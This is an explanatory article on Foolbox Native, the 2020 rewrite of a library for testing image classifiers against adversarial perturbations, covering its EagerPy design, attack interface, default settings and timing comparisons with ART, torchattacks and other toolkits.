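# Foolbox Native: the 2020 rewrite of the Foolbox robustness library for PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX

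## Measuring robustness, and why Foolbox was rewritten

Foolbox is an open-source Python library for measuring how easily small, deliberate changes to an input make a machine learning model fail. Jonas Rauber, Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen released it in 2017. Three years later, they and Roland Zimmermann rewrote it from scratch as Foolbox 3, also called Foolbox Native. *Foolbox Native* (Rauber, Zimmermann et al., 2020), a short paper in the Journal of Open Source Software, presents it as the first toolbox of its kind to be both fast and framework-agnostic. A framework is software for building and running models, such as PyTorch, TensorFlow or JAX, and a framework-agnostic library works with models from several of them.

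### Adversarial examples, norms and epsilon

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. An attack is an algorithm that searches for such inputs, and researchers mostly run attacks to test their own models. Random testing would miss most of what attacks find. If a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*). Attacks usually guide their search with the model's gradient, which shows how the output would change if each pixel value rose or fell a little.

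The size of a perturbation is usually measured with a norm. Suppose a grey image has four pixels, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and an attack brightens one pixel by 0.03, darkens another by 0.04 and leaves the rest alone. The L0 norm is the number of changed pixels, which is 2. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the changes, 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.07. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the original and changed images, √(0.03² + 0.04²) = 0.05. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, which is 0.04. Epsilon is the largest perturbation that a test allows, in whichever norm the test uses. This perturbation fits within an L-infinity epsilon of 0.05 but is too big for one of 0.03.

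Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack within a given epsilon. At epsilon zero it equals ordinary accuracy. The README of *foolbox-native*, the prototype from which Foolbox 3 grew, gives a small example. It tests ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, on sixteen ImageNet photographs, and the model classifies fifteen correctly, an accuracy of 0.9375. An iterative attack then alters the photographs within an L-infinity epsilon of 0.03, which is less than 8 on the usual 0-to-255 brightness scale, and accuracy falls to 0.0. A similar attack with an L2 epsilon of 2.0 also reduces it to 0.0. The two epsilons can't be compared directly because they use different norms. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an L2 change of 2.0 spread evenly over them moves each one by only about 0.005.

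Norms don't capture many ways of changing an image, such as rotating it. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting a highly limited representation of real threats, but they defend its use because it is well defined and because a model that fails there will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

### Fixed-epsilon and minimization attacks

One way to test a model is to choose epsilon in advance and look for an error within that distance of the original image. The best-known attack of this kind is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at the original image or a random point nearby, computes the gradient of the model's loss (a measure of how wrong the prediction is), and takes a small step that raises the loss. If the result is more than epsilon from the original, PGD moves it back within that distance, and then it repeats the process. The iterative attack in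 the ResNet example is nearly the same algorithm without the random start. For each image, PGD shows only whether it found an error within the chosen epsilon.

A minimization attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error. DeepFool treats the model as linear near the image, steps towards the closest boundary between classes, and repeats from the new position. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimizes a weighted sum of the size of the change and a penalty that disappears once the model errs. It also searches for the right weighting, which makes it strong but slow.

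If a minimization attack finds that four images need changes of 0.004, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, robust accuracy is 50% at an epsilon of 0.01 and 25% at 0.03. The same run gives robust accuracy at every other epsilon, whereas PGD would need a new run for each. In *AttackBench*, a benchmark of attacks, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) plot robust accuracy as a curve that falls as epsilon grows. They point out that a success rate at a single epsilon does not show whether an attack would succeed at larger ones, and an attack that still fails when allowed to change the image a great deal is probably faulty.

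### Why a shared library matters

Testers usually can't compute a model's true worst-case accuracy, so they estimate it by running attacks. Because an attack can miss adversarial examples that exist, the measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Bugs in the attack's code tend to raise the measured accuracy, which means a high score may come from a broken attack rather than a robust model.

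Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) made this argument for CleverHans, an earlier TensorFlow library, in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. They wrote that benchmarks without a standard implementation are not comparable, because a good result may come from a robust model or may "merely indicate a weak implementation" of the attack. Carlini and colleagues, including Rauber and Brendel, later reported from experience that very often an attack fails only because of a correctable error in how someone applied it.

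Papernot and colleagues went too far when they assured researchers that, with CleverHans, high accuracy on a benchmark corresponds to a robust model. Their example of a properly reported result is 97.9% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) at an epsilon of 0.3. FGSM takes a single gradient step, and Carlini and colleagues advise against ever using it as the only attack, since many defences stop it almost perfectly. They also consider it insufficient to test a new defence using existing attacks with default settings. A shared library spares researchers from writing their own PGD and risking bugs, but they still have to choose the right attack. The library's code may also have faults. Cinà and colleagues found that different implementations of the same attack can give significantly different results.

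### The first Foolbox

In the machine learning workshop report *Foolbox*, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) took the minimization view of robustness, defining a model's robustness R as the average of ρ(x) over many inputs x, where ρ(x) is the smallest distance d(x, x + δ) for which the changed input x + δ is adversarial. Since finding the true minimum is close to impossible in practice, they proposed running as many attacks as possible on each input and keeping the smallest perturbation any of them found. This was difficult because most published attacks had either no public code or code for only one framework, and implementations of the same attack differed in their details.

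The library has five parts. A model makes a prediction from an input. A criterion defines what counts as adversarial. By default this is any wrong label, but a user can instead require a particular wrong label, or require that the correct label fall outside the model's top k predictions. A distance measure gives the size of the change to the input. An attack takes an input and its correct label and searches for a change that meets the criterion. The fifth part is the resulting adversarial perturbation, which Foolbox can return as an object together with its size and the model, criterion and distance measure used to find it.

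Foolbox built the search for the smallest change into the attacks themselves. FGSM normally takes a step whose size, epsilon, is set by the user. Foolbox's version instead searched for the smallest step that fools the model. Rauber and colleagues supplied more than fifteen attacks of this kind. They also told users to report the Foolbox version with every result, because even a minor release could change the numbers.

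In 2017 Foolbox accepted models from six frameworks: TensorFlow, PyTorch, Keras, Theano, Lasagne and MXNet. Its documentation for version 2.3.0 shows that it also supported JAX by late 2019. The same attacks worked with all of them because they operated only on arrays from NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical work. A thin wrapper around each model took these arrays as input and returned predictions and gradients.

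That route was slow because NumPy runs on the computer's main processor, the CPU, while large models usually run on a graphics chip, the GPU, which has its own memory. A forty-step attack had to copy the image to the GPU and the gradient back forty times, and it did its own arithmetic on the CPU in between. *EagerPy* (Rauber, Bethge and Brendel, 2020) identifies both the copying and the work left on the CPU as sources of overhead. The original attacks also took one image at a time, although a GPU is most efficient when processing a whole batch of inputs in one pass.

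### From version 2 to the 2020 paper

Version 2 added support for running attacks on batches of inputs. PyPI, the public Python package index, lists the first beta on 21 May 2019 and version 2.0.0 on 23 October. According to the release notes in ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native*, the beta supported batches for only a few attacks and 2.0.0 for almost all of them. The notes for 2.0.0 also list a "zoo" of ready-made models and defences, and a threshold that stops an attack once it has found a small enough perturbation. Both had appeared in some form in 2018, the zoo in version 1.8.0 and the threshold in 1.5.0, so batch support was the main change, though the attacks still went through NumPy.

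Version 2.2.0, released five days after 2.0.0, added support for extensions, which Rauber used for his prototype, *foolbox-native*. The prototype ran attacks on native PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX tensors, which are arrays in each framework's own format that can stay on the GPU throughout the attack. Models from other frameworks could still use the old wrappers, but this was slower.

The README of *foolbox-native* lists its differences from Foolbox. Its interface might change at any time, and it had very few attacks. It also made no general guarantee about an attack's output. Users had to check whether the returned images were adversarial, and whether the perturbation kept to a given size depended on the attack. Foolbox searched for the smallest perturbation and guaranteed that its output was adversarial.

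The missing guarantee is the most important of these differences. The 2017 design built the search for a minimum into every attack, so users could not easily get it wrong. In the prototype's ResNet example, the user instead sets epsilon and the step size, runs the attack, and measures accuracy separately. The old strategy of combining attacks survived in a different form in another README example, which evaluates five attacks at nine L2 epsilons from 0 to 128 and plots robust accuracy against epsilon.

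Rauber archived the prototype on 8 February 2020, with a notice on GitHub's *foolbox native* page that it was now part of Foolbox. The first beta of version 3 followed on 15 February. Its PyPI page had only a note that Foolbox 3.0 was in the making and a reference to the instructions for 2.0. Version 3.0.0 came out on 22 March. Rauber seems to have done most of the programming over the project's life, since ecosyste.ms lists 1,024 of its 1,437 commits (recorded code changes) under that name.

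According to PyPI's *Foolbox Native* page for the release, the developers built version 3 on EagerPy instead of NumPy. EagerPy is their own library, and it passes each operation to the model's framework. The release notes say that they also rewrote "all attacks" with real batch support. That can only mean the attacks in the new version, because some old ones were added later. HopSkipJump was added in 3.1.0 in the summer of 2020, and the pointwise attack, which Foolbox had offered since 2018, in 3.3.2 in March 2022. Version 3 also dropped Theano, Lasagne and MXNet, leaving PyTorch and TensorFlow, the two dominant frameworks at the time, and JAX, a newer one.

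The journal received the manuscript on 10 August 2020 and published it on 27 September, six months after Foolbox 3.0.0 was released. Version 3.2.0, which added the paper to the code repository, came out on 26 September. Version 3.2.1 followed twenty minutes later so that the research archive Zenodo could store a copy.

Rauber and colleagues give two reasons for the rewrite. Modern models take a lot of computation to run, and an attack has to run them many times, so speed limits how thorough a test can be. Researchers also build their models in different frameworks, and comparing them fairly requires the same attacks in each. A tool for one framework can be fast, and the old Foolbox supported many frameworks, but Rauber and colleagues claim that theirs is the first robustness toolbox to be "both fast and framework-agnostic". Attack developers could also write a new attack once instead of once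 per framework.

The claim comes from the paper itself. Anyone can check which frameworks Foolbox supports by reading the code, but checking "fast" requires timings, including those of rival libraries for "first". The paper prints neither. Version 3.2.0 added a speed comparison to the repository, but the release notes describe it as a comparison of Foolbox 1, 2 and 3.

As evidence of use, the authors point to more than 220 citations and 1,500 stars on GitHub, which users give to projects they like. Those are good numbers for a research tool, though they mostly reflect use of the versions that the rewrite replaced. In August 2020 the project page still listed the 2017 report as the one to cite, and users had been starring the repository since June 2017.

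## The design of Foolbox 3 in its code and documentation

The 2020 claim that Foolbox is framework-agnostic depends on EagerPy, the library that replaced NumPy in the attacks. EagerPy's code shows how a single version of an attack can run in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX, and why the attack no longer needs to copy data between GPU and CPU.

### EagerPy

PyTorch and TensorFlow offer many of the same operations under different names, so code written for one fails in the other. For example, to add up the numbers in a tensor along one dimension, a PyTorch user calls `sum` and sets `dim`, while a TensorFlow user calls `reduce_sum` and sets `axis`.

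EagerPy hides these differences behind a wrapper. Its function `astensor` wraps a native tensor in an EagerPy tensor, a small Python object that holds a reference to the original rather than a copy. Each framework has its own class of EagerPy tensor, and all the classes have the same methods. When an attack calls `sum` on a wrapped PyTorch tensor, EagerPy calls PyTorch's own function, and PyTorch does the calculation on the device that already holds the tensor. The result is another wrapped tensor, whose `.raw` attribute is the native tensor.

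In the EagerPy paper, Rauber and colleagues illustrate this with a function that computes an L2 norm. It wraps its input, evaluates `x.square().sum().sqrt()` and returns a native tensor from the same framework as the input, whether PyTorch or TensorFlow. For the numbers 1, 2 and 3, the result is about 3.74. If the numbers start on the GPU, they stay there through all three operations, without the copying that NumPy required.

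According to the paper, the wrapper has "virtually no computational overhead". This is plausible because EagerPy adds only a little Python code around each operation and leaves the arithmetic to the framework, but the paper includes no timings to support the claim.

The approach depends on eager execution, in which a framework carries out each operation as soon as the program reaches it. Theano and the first version of TensorFlow required users to define the whole computation as a graph before running it. By 2020 both PyTorch and TensorFlow executed eagerly by default, so a thin translation layer was enough. Theano's reliance on graphs probably explains why Foolbox 3 dropped it. To support another eager framework, developers would have to add its translations to EagerPy, but they could leave the attacks mostly unchanged.

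Functions with the same name can behave differently across frameworks, so EagerPy also has a large set of tests that check whether the frameworks give consistent results. The tests run on every proposed change, and developers can merge new code only if it passes.

The attack libraries AdverTorch and CleverHans avoided the translation problem because AdverTorch supported only PyTorch and CleverHans had traditionally supported only TensorFlow. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) works with several frameworks, but Rauber and colleagues argue in the Foolbox Native paper that it follows the original Foolbox's design and so has the same performance problem. They infer this from the design and give no measurements of ART.

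Foolbox 3 may not be entirely native. Version 3.0.3 updated Numba and fixed the Brendel-Bethge attack, according to release notes collected by ecosyste.ms. Numba speeds up Python code that works on NumPy arrays, so part of that attack apparently still uses NumPy.

EagerPy and Foolbox both have type annotations, which specify what kind of value each function takes and returns. Python ignores them when it runs a program, but a checking tool can use them beforehand to find mistakes such as passing a list where a function needs a tensor. Type checking doesn't catch errors in an attack's logic. It could easily miss a bug like the one fixed in version 3.3.3, where a variant of PGD named after the Adam optimizer, a method for choosing gradient steps, had not been using Adam.

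### Gradients

Gradients were the hardest part to unify because the frameworks organise the calculation differently. In PyTorch, the programmer marks the input as requiring a gradient, computes the loss and calls `backward`. PyTorch then stores the gradient on the input, and the programmer has to clear it before the next step. TensorFlow records the computation on a "gradient tape" as it runs, and the programmer then requests the gradient from the tape. In JAX, the programmer writes the computation as a function, and JAX turns it into a second function that returns the gradient.

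EagerPy reproduces JAX's approach in PyTorch and TensorFlow, so an attack's code is the same in all three frameworks. The attack defines a function that computes the loss and passes it, with an input, to `value_and_grad`, which returns the loss and its gradient at that input. EagerPy marks the input as requiring a gradient and calls `backward` for a PyTorch model, and uses a tape for a TensorFlow model.

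The paper's example uses the sum of squares, x₁² + x₂² + x₃². At [1, 2, 3] its value is 1 + 4 + 9 = 14. The derivative of x² is 2x, so the gradient is [2, 4, 6], and `value_and_grad` returns both the value and the gradient. A small rise in the third number has three times the effect of the same rise in the first. If the sum were a model's loss, FGSM with a step of 0.01 would raise all three numbers by 0.01, because all three gradients are positive. The rise in the loss estimated from the gradient is 0.01 × (2 + 4 + 6) = 0.12, and the actual rise is 0.1203.

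In a real attack, the function runs the images through the model and returns the loss. The gradient has one entry for every pixel value. A variant called `value_aux_and_grad` also returns other results of the same computation, so an attack can get the model's predictions without running the model again.

### Attacks on whole batches

Version 2 could send batches to the model, but its developers wrote each attack for one image at a time. According to Foolbox's *Development* page, an attack that supported batches needed a method called `as_generator`, with the Python keyword `yield` at every call to the model. `yield` pauses a function until the calling program resumes it, and the program can pass in a value when it does. For sixteen images, Foolbox could start sixteen copies of the attack, pause each one when it needed the model, and combine their inputs into a single batch. The GPU received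 full batches, but each copy still did the arithmetic for its own image separately in NumPy.

In version 3, an attack takes and returns a whole batch. For sixteen colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the batch is an array of about 2.4 million numbers. One step of PGD computes the gradient for the entire array, takes the sign of every entry, adds the step and pulls the result back within epsilon. The framework does each of these calculations as one operation on all sixteen images. This distinguishes the "real batch support" that Rauber and colleagues advertise in the current README from the "batch support" of version 2.

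Writing an attack for batches takes more care, because images in the same batch can need different treatment. For example, the decoupled direction and norm attack (DDN), which searches for the smallest L2 perturbation, shrinks the perturbation when it fools the model and enlarges it when it doesn't. In a batch, it has to shrink the perturbations for some images and enlarge them for others in the same step.

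The Boundary Attack needs only the model's final decision, not its gradients. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as the original blended with random noise, and moves it towards the original in small steps while trying to keep it misclassified. Foolbox's current documentation lists several differences from the original implementation, one of which is that images in a batch "can currently influence each other a bit". An image could therefore get a slightly different result depending on which other images are in the batch. The documentation does not give the size of this effect. The same warning was already there for the first releases of version 3.

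Version 3's batched Boundary Attack also does not use 64-bit numbers. Version 2 let users choose between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, and Foolbox's *Decision-based attacks* page describes the higher precision as possibly slower but more stable. A tester who needs each image's result to be independent of the others can run the attack on one image at a time, but loses the benefit of batching.

### The new interface

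The README for version 2, Foolbox's *Python toolbox to create adversarial examples that fool neural networks*, has an example that comes down to two lines:

```
attack = foolbox.attacks.FGSM(fmodel)
adversarials = attack(images, labels)
```

Here `fmodel` is the user's model inside a Foolbox wrapper. The equivalent code in version 3, with PGD as the attack, looks like this:

```
attack = fb.attacks.LinfPGD()
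raw, clipped, success = attack(fmodel, images, labels, epsilons=[0.01, 0.03, 0.1])
```

In version 2, the user created an attack for a particular model, criterion and distance measure, then chose settings such as the number of steps when running it. In version 3, the user chooses the number of steps when creating the attack and supplies the model when running it. One attack object with fixed settings can therefore test several models, which suits a library meant for comparing them. Only the wrapper around the model depends on the framework. A PyTorch user writes `PyTorchModel`, and a JAX user writes `JAXModel`.

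The meaning of `epsilons` changed between versions 2 and 3. In version 2, according to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks* page, FGSM's `epsilons` were the step sizes to try. By default, the attack tried up to 1,000 sizes between 0 and 1 and stopped at the first that fooled the model. In version 3, `epsilons` are limits on the size of the perturbation, and the attack returns a result for each, so reusing a list of values from version 2 code runs a different test.

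PGD changed in a similar way. The version 2 attack had an `epsilon` of 0.3, but by default it used this value only to start a binary search for the smallest epsilon that worked. The search had 20 steps by default, and each was a PGD run of up to 40 gradient steps, so one image could need around 800 gradient steps unless runs stopped early. Users who wanted to test at a fixed epsilon had to turn the search off.

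The old README example shows why the new meaning is useful. Its attack reduces accuracy to zero, but it could change pixels by as much as their full range, so the result does not show how small a change was enough. To find that out, the user had to request special `Adversarial` objects and read the distances from them. Version 3 requires the user to choose a limit, and the result applies to that limit.

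The new call returns three things, which are defined in *Adding Adversarial Attacks*, a page of Foolbox's official guide. The raw results are the images as the attack produced them. The clipped results are the same images after Foolbox has reduced any perturbation larger than epsilon. The success table records whether the attack succeeded within each epsilon, with one row per epsilon and one column per image. If the user passes a single epsilon instead of a list, the table has a single row.

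Suppose an attack fools the model with a perturbation of 0.05 when epsilon is 0.03. The raw image exceeds the limit, and after it is clipped to that limit it may no longer fool the model. Measuring accuracy on the raw images would therefore make the model look less robust than it is, so Foolbox's official example script *single_attack_pytorch_resnet18.py* uses the clipped images when it checks the results by hand.

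The success table partly replaces version 2's guarantee that its output was adversarial. Version 2 returned NaN ("not a number") for failed attacks. Version 3 returns an image whether or not the attack succeeded, and the table shows which attempts failed. Users who ignore the table can still mistake a failed attempt for an adversarial example.

### How Foolbox handles several epsilons

Most attacks in Foolbox 3 inherit from one of two base classes, which contain their shared code. `FixedEpsilonAttack`, used for attacks such as FGSM and PGD, runs the attack once for every epsilon in the list. The other base class, used for minimization attacks such as Carlini-Wagner and the Boundary Attack, runs the attack only once and then compares the smallest perturbation found for each image with every epsilon. In both cases, someone writing a new attack mainly writes the search and names the norm, and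 the base class produces the three results.

The example in the current README runs L-infinity PGD at eight epsilons. PGD takes 40 steps per epsilon by default, so the call needs 8 × 40 = 320 steps. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), a later addition to Foolbox, takes 100 steps by default for any number of epsilons, so PGD takes fewer steps only for one or two epsilons. The comparison is similar for L2, where PGD takes 50 steps per epsilon by default, or 400 for eight, and DDN takes 100 in total.

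A minimization attack can also require far more computation. By default, the Carlini-Wagner attack runs up to 10,000 steps for each of nine weightings, or 90,000 in all, though it can stop early. L2 PGD could test 1,800 epsilons in 90,000 steps. Running an attack once saves time only if that run is reasonably short.

Suppose a minimization attack finds that four images need perturbations of 0.004, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.4, and the user asks about epsilons of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. The success table and the robust accuracy are then:

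| Epsilon | Image 1 (0.004) | Image 2 (0.02) | Image 3 (0.05) | Image 4 (0.4) | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | success | failure | failure | failure | 75% |
| 0.03 | success | success | failure | failure | 50% |
| 0.1 | success | success | success | failure | 25% |

Robust accuracy is one minus the share of successes in each row. The official example script calculates it this way for thirteen epsilons between 0 and 1. In *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, Croce and Hein (2019) present it as an advantage of their minimization attack that one run gives robust accuracy at every epsilon.

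When robust accuracy is computed from the distances found in a single run, it can only stay the same or fall as epsilon grows. This isn't guaranteed with PGD, which runs a new search at each epsilon, usually from a new random point. PGD might find an adversarial example at epsilon 0.01 but fail on the same image at 0.03, even though the first example is also within the larger limit. A tester can correct for this by counting a success at any smaller epsilon as a success at the larger one.

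Both base classes also have a `repeat` method, which runs an attack several times and keeps the best result. This helps attacks with a random start, since another starting point may lead to an adversarial example that the first run missed. Each repetition runs the whole attack again, so five repetitions of 40-step PGD at eight epsilons take 1,600 steps.

### Default settings

L-infinity PGD in Foolbox 3 takes steps of one thirtieth of epsilon by default. Each step changes a pixel value by 0.001 when epsilon is 0.03, and by 0.01 when epsilon is 0.3. Version 2 used a fixed step of 0.01 alongside its starting epsilon of 0.3. A user who turned off its search and lowered epsilon to 0.03, but left the step size unchanged, would have taken steps of a third of epsilon. The relative step prevents this, although users can still set an absolute size.

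Forty steps of this size can move a pixel by at most 1.33 times epsilon, which is enough to reach the limit from the original image. But PGD now starts at a random point by default, and a pixel that starts at one end of its allowed range would have to move by twice epsilon to reach the other. More steps may therefore find adversarial examples that the default run misses. In version 2, the name `PGD` referred to a slightly different attack that started from the original image, and users had to choose `RandomPGD` for a random start.

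Defaults have also changed within version 3. According to Foolbox's documentation for the first releases, DDN took 10 steps by default instead of 100. It started with a perturbation of size 1.0 and changed the size by 5% at each step. Ten reductions of 5% bring the size down only to about 0.6, so the attack would greatly overstate the distance for an image that needed a change of 0.1. A hundred reductions can bring the size below 0.01. Results from "DDN with default settings" are therefore not comparable across versions of Foolbox 3, and papers that use them should report both the version and the number of steps.

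## Timing tests against earlier versions and other libraries

EagerPy avoids copying data through NumPy but adds a layer of Python code that a PyTorch-only library doesn't need. Timing tests can show whether Foolbox 3 is faster than its earlier versions and ART, and how close it comes to libraries written for a single framework. Everyone who ran these tests develops one of the libraries involved.

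### The other libraries

CleverHans was the first attack library, and Rauber and colleagues described it in 2020 as the most popular alternative to Foolbox. By then, its developers had announced plans to support frameworks other than TensorFlow. IBM developed ART, and the research institute Borealis AI developed AdverTorch, which was inspired by the original Foolbox.

The Foolbox Native paper does not discuss torchattacks, another PyTorch-only library, which Kim (2020) described soon afterwards in *Torchattacks*. The library expects pixel values between 0 and 1 and a model that returns a single vector of class scores. Its users can also call Foolbox, and its README has example code that wraps Foolbox's Brendel-Bethge attack so that it behaves like any other attack in torchattacks.

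| Library | Frameworks | Defences | Latest known activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CleverHans | TensorFlow, PyTorch | 1 | contribution in 2023 |
| ART | TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch | 37 | contribution in 2024 |
| AdverTorch | PyTorch | 3 | contribution in 2022 |
| torchattacks | PyTorch | none built in | version 3.5.1, packaged for Arch Linux in January 2025 |
| Foolbox 3 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX | none | contribution in 2024 |

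The numbers of defences and the years of the last contributions come from *AdvSecureNet* (2024), in which Catal and Günther compared seven toolkits on 26 June 2024, including their own PyTorch toolkit of the same name. For ART and Foolbox, "2024" therefore means only that someone had contributed in the first half of that year. The packaging date for torchattacks comes from AUR's *python-torchattacks* (2023), a page in the Arch Linux user repository.

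CleverHans has changed most since the Foolbox paper. By June 2024 it supported PyTorch, which was part of its developers' plan. AdverTorch had received no contributions since 2022. Catal and Günther classed five of the seven toolkits as no longer actively maintained.

A defence is a method for making a model harder to fool. The most common is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. ART has by far the most defences, and it also has the most attacks, with 60 attacks to Foolbox's 31. Foolbox only tests models, so training a more robust one requires another library or custom code.

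### Foolbox 3 against Foolbox 1 and 2

According to Foolbox's PyPI page, version 3 is "much faster" than versions 1 and 2. The page refers to a basic comparison in the repository's performance folder.

A large speedup is plausible because the rewrite removed so much copying and CPU work, but its size depends heavily on the settings because the versions do different work by default. Version 2's PGD could take about 800 gradient steps per image in its search for the smallest epsilon, while version 3 takes 40 for a single epsilon. Version 3 could therefore finish 20 times faster even if each gradient step took as long as before. To measure the gain from native tensors alone, a tester would have to turn off version 2's search and give both versions the same epsilon, step size, number of steps and batch of images.

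### Two comparisons on CIFAR-10

Kim, in *Adversarial-Attacks-PyTorch*, the README of torchattacks 3.2.6 from April 2022, compares torchattacks with Foolbox and ART. The test used the first 50 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and a GeForce RTX 2080 GPU. Kim took three models from RobustBench, a public collection of models for robustness research. One is an ordinary model, and the developers of the other two, Wong2020Fast and Rice2020Overfitting, trained them to resist attacks. The times are in milliseconds:

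| Attack | Library | Ordinary model | Wong2020Fast | Rice2020Overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | torchattacks | 54 | 5 | 82 |
| | Foolbox | 15 | 8 | 30 |
| | ART | 214 | 59 | 768 |
| PGD, L-infinity | torchattacks | 174 | 52 | 1,348 |
| | Foolbox | 354 | 56 | 1,856 |
| | ART | 1,384 | 437 | 4,704 |
| PGD, L2 | torchattacks | 184 | 52 | 1,377 |
| | Foolbox | 396 | 57 | 1,968 |
| | ART | 1,364 | 429 | 4,777 |
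| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | torchattacks | 2,596 | 3,795 | 43,484 |
| | Foolbox | 2,668 | 3,928 | 44,418 |
| | ART | 196,738 | 66,067 | 694,972 |

For FGSM and both kinds of PGD, the three libraries produced the same robust accuracy on each model, so the times for these attacks compare equally successful runs. L-infinity PGD, for example, reduced accuracy to 0% on the ordinary model, 44% on Wong2020Fast and 58% on Rice2020Overfitting in all three. Different libraries' versions of the same attack can vary in strength. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), a summary of later AttackBench tests, reports that ART's version of APGD, a PGD variant, performed far worse than the one in another library, AdvLib.

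The Carlini-Wagner results differed between libraries. On Wong2020Fast, the model still classified 7 of the 50 images correctly after torchattacks' version, 12 after ART's and 16 after Foolbox's. Torchattacks fooled the model on more images than Foolbox but made larger changes, with an average L2 distance of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for Foolbox. Kim probably used a much shorter search than Foolbox's default, which allows up to 90,000 steps, because the Carlini-Wagner run took less than four seconds. Foolbox's FGSM took 8 milliseconds for one step on this model, and at that rate 90,000 steps would take 12 minutes.

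Catal and Günther ran a larger test. They attacked the whole CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 images, on a ResNet-50 model with a GeForce RTX 2080 Ti. They used FGSM and PGD with 20 steps, and included ARES, another robustness toolkit. PGD-20 takes 19 more gradient steps than FGSM, so dividing the difference between the two times by 19 gives a rough cost for each additional step over the whole training set:

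| Library | FGSM, minutes | PGD-20, minutes | Each additional step, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdverTorch | 0.19 | 3.63 | 10.9 |
| CleverHans | 0.25 | 3.87 | 11.4 |
| Foolbox | 0.38 | 3.67 | 10.4 |
| AdvSecureNet | 0.40 | 3.48 | 9.7 |
| ARES | 0.45 | 3.05 | 8.2 |
| ART | 0.82 | 11.00 | 32.1 |

Kim had an interest in making his own library look good, as did Catal and Günther. Even so, Kim's table includes FGSM runs in which Foolbox was faster, and Catal and Günther report that ARES was faster than AdvSecureNet at PGD on a single GPU. Catal and Günther also had no obvious reason to favour Foolbox over AdverTorch, CleverHans or ART, so their figures for those four libraries are more useful than a test by any of the four teams would be.

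### Foolbox and ART

ART was much slower than Foolbox in both tests. For PGD, it took between 2.4 and 7.8 times as long in Kim's table, and Catal and Günther measured 3.0 times as long for PGD-20. The largest gap was for Carlini-Wagner on the ordinary model, where all three libraries fooled the model on every image. Foolbox took 2.7 seconds and changed the images by an average L2 distance of 0.40, compared with 197 seconds and 0.59 for ART.

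These results support the 2020 claim that Foolbox was faster than the other framework-agnostic library. An earlier version of Kim's table, on PyPI's *Adversarial Attacks for PyTorch* page from early 2021, within months of the paper, has the same ranking. ART's FGSM took 1.5 times as long as Foolbox's on one model, 8 times on another and 17 times on a third.

The tests don't establish why ART was slower. Rauber and colleagues blamed a design inherited from the original Foolbox. Copying between GPU and CPU should have caused a similar delay for all three of Kim's models, because the images were the same. But for L-infinity PGD, ART took 0.4 seconds longer than Foolbox on Wong2020Fast and 2.8 seconds longer on Rice2020Overfitting. Something that depends on the model, such as smaller batches or more gradient steps, must also have contributed.

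Catal and Günther also timed one round of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with a single GPU. In this test, however, ART took 4.87 minutes, slightly less than AdvSecureNet's 5.07 and far less than ARES's 15.9.

### The cost of supporting several frameworks

This overhead appears small in Catal and Günther's PGD-20 timings. Foolbox took 3.67 minutes and the PyTorch-only AdverTorch took 3.63, a difference of about 1%. Foolbox was slightly faster than CleverHans, but ARES took 17% less time than Foolbox.

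In the FGSM test, however, Foolbox took twice as long as AdverTorch, 0.38 minutes against 0.19. Its gradient steps were no slower, as each additional step took an estimated 10.4 seconds in Foolbox and 10.9 in AdverTorch. Foolbox seems instead to spend extra time once per batch, which matters for a one-step attack but makes little difference over 20 steps. Part of that extra time may be the success check. Kim notes that Foolbox calculates accuracy in the same call that produces the adversarial images, so its true attack times may be shorter than the recorded ones.

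Kim's PGD results look worse for Foolbox. Foolbox's L-infinity PGD took 2.0 times as long as torchattacks' on the ordinary model, 1.1 times as long on Wong2020Fast and 1.4 times as long on Rice2020Overfitting. The accuracy calculation can't explain the doubling on the ordinary model, because it requires only one more pass of the images through the model. Foolbox took 180 milliseconds longer there, which is more than the 174 milliseconds torchattacks needed for the entire attack.

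EagerPy isn't a convincing explanation for the delay either. It adds the same few Python calls to each step whichever model is under attack, so the delay should be roughly constant in milliseconds, but it was 180, 4 and 508 milliseconds on the three models. If Foolbox had run more steps than torchattacks, all three times should have risen by about the same proportion, and they didn't.

Timing errors are a more likely cause. If PGD used the same number of steps on every model, it should have taken a similar multiple of FGSM's time on each. With torchattacks, PGD took 3 times as long as FGSM on the ordinary model, 10 times as long on Wong2020Fast and 16 times as long on Rice2020Overfitting. Times this short are easy to get wrong because the first run on a GPU often includes one-off setup work. PyTorch also lets a program continue before the GPU has finished, so a timer that doesn't wait can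 miss some of the work.

Foolbox's FGSM times on Wong2020Fast also varied widely between editions of the README. Kim recorded 15 milliseconds in the December 2020 edition on PyPI, 34 in early 2021 and 8 in 2022, all on the same type of GPU. Torchattacks took 15, 15 and 5 milliseconds in the same editions. On Rice2020Overfitting, Foolbox was faster than torchattacks in all three.

Kim's longest runs are less sensitive to such errors. For Carlini-Wagner, Foolbox took only 2% to 4% longer than torchattacks on all three models. The two versions fooled different numbers of images on the robust models, but on the ordinary model both fooled all 50 with the same average distance of 0.40, and Foolbox took 3% longer. With the PGD-20 result, this makes it likely that supporting several frameworks slows a long Foolbox attack on a PyTorch model by no more than a few per cent.

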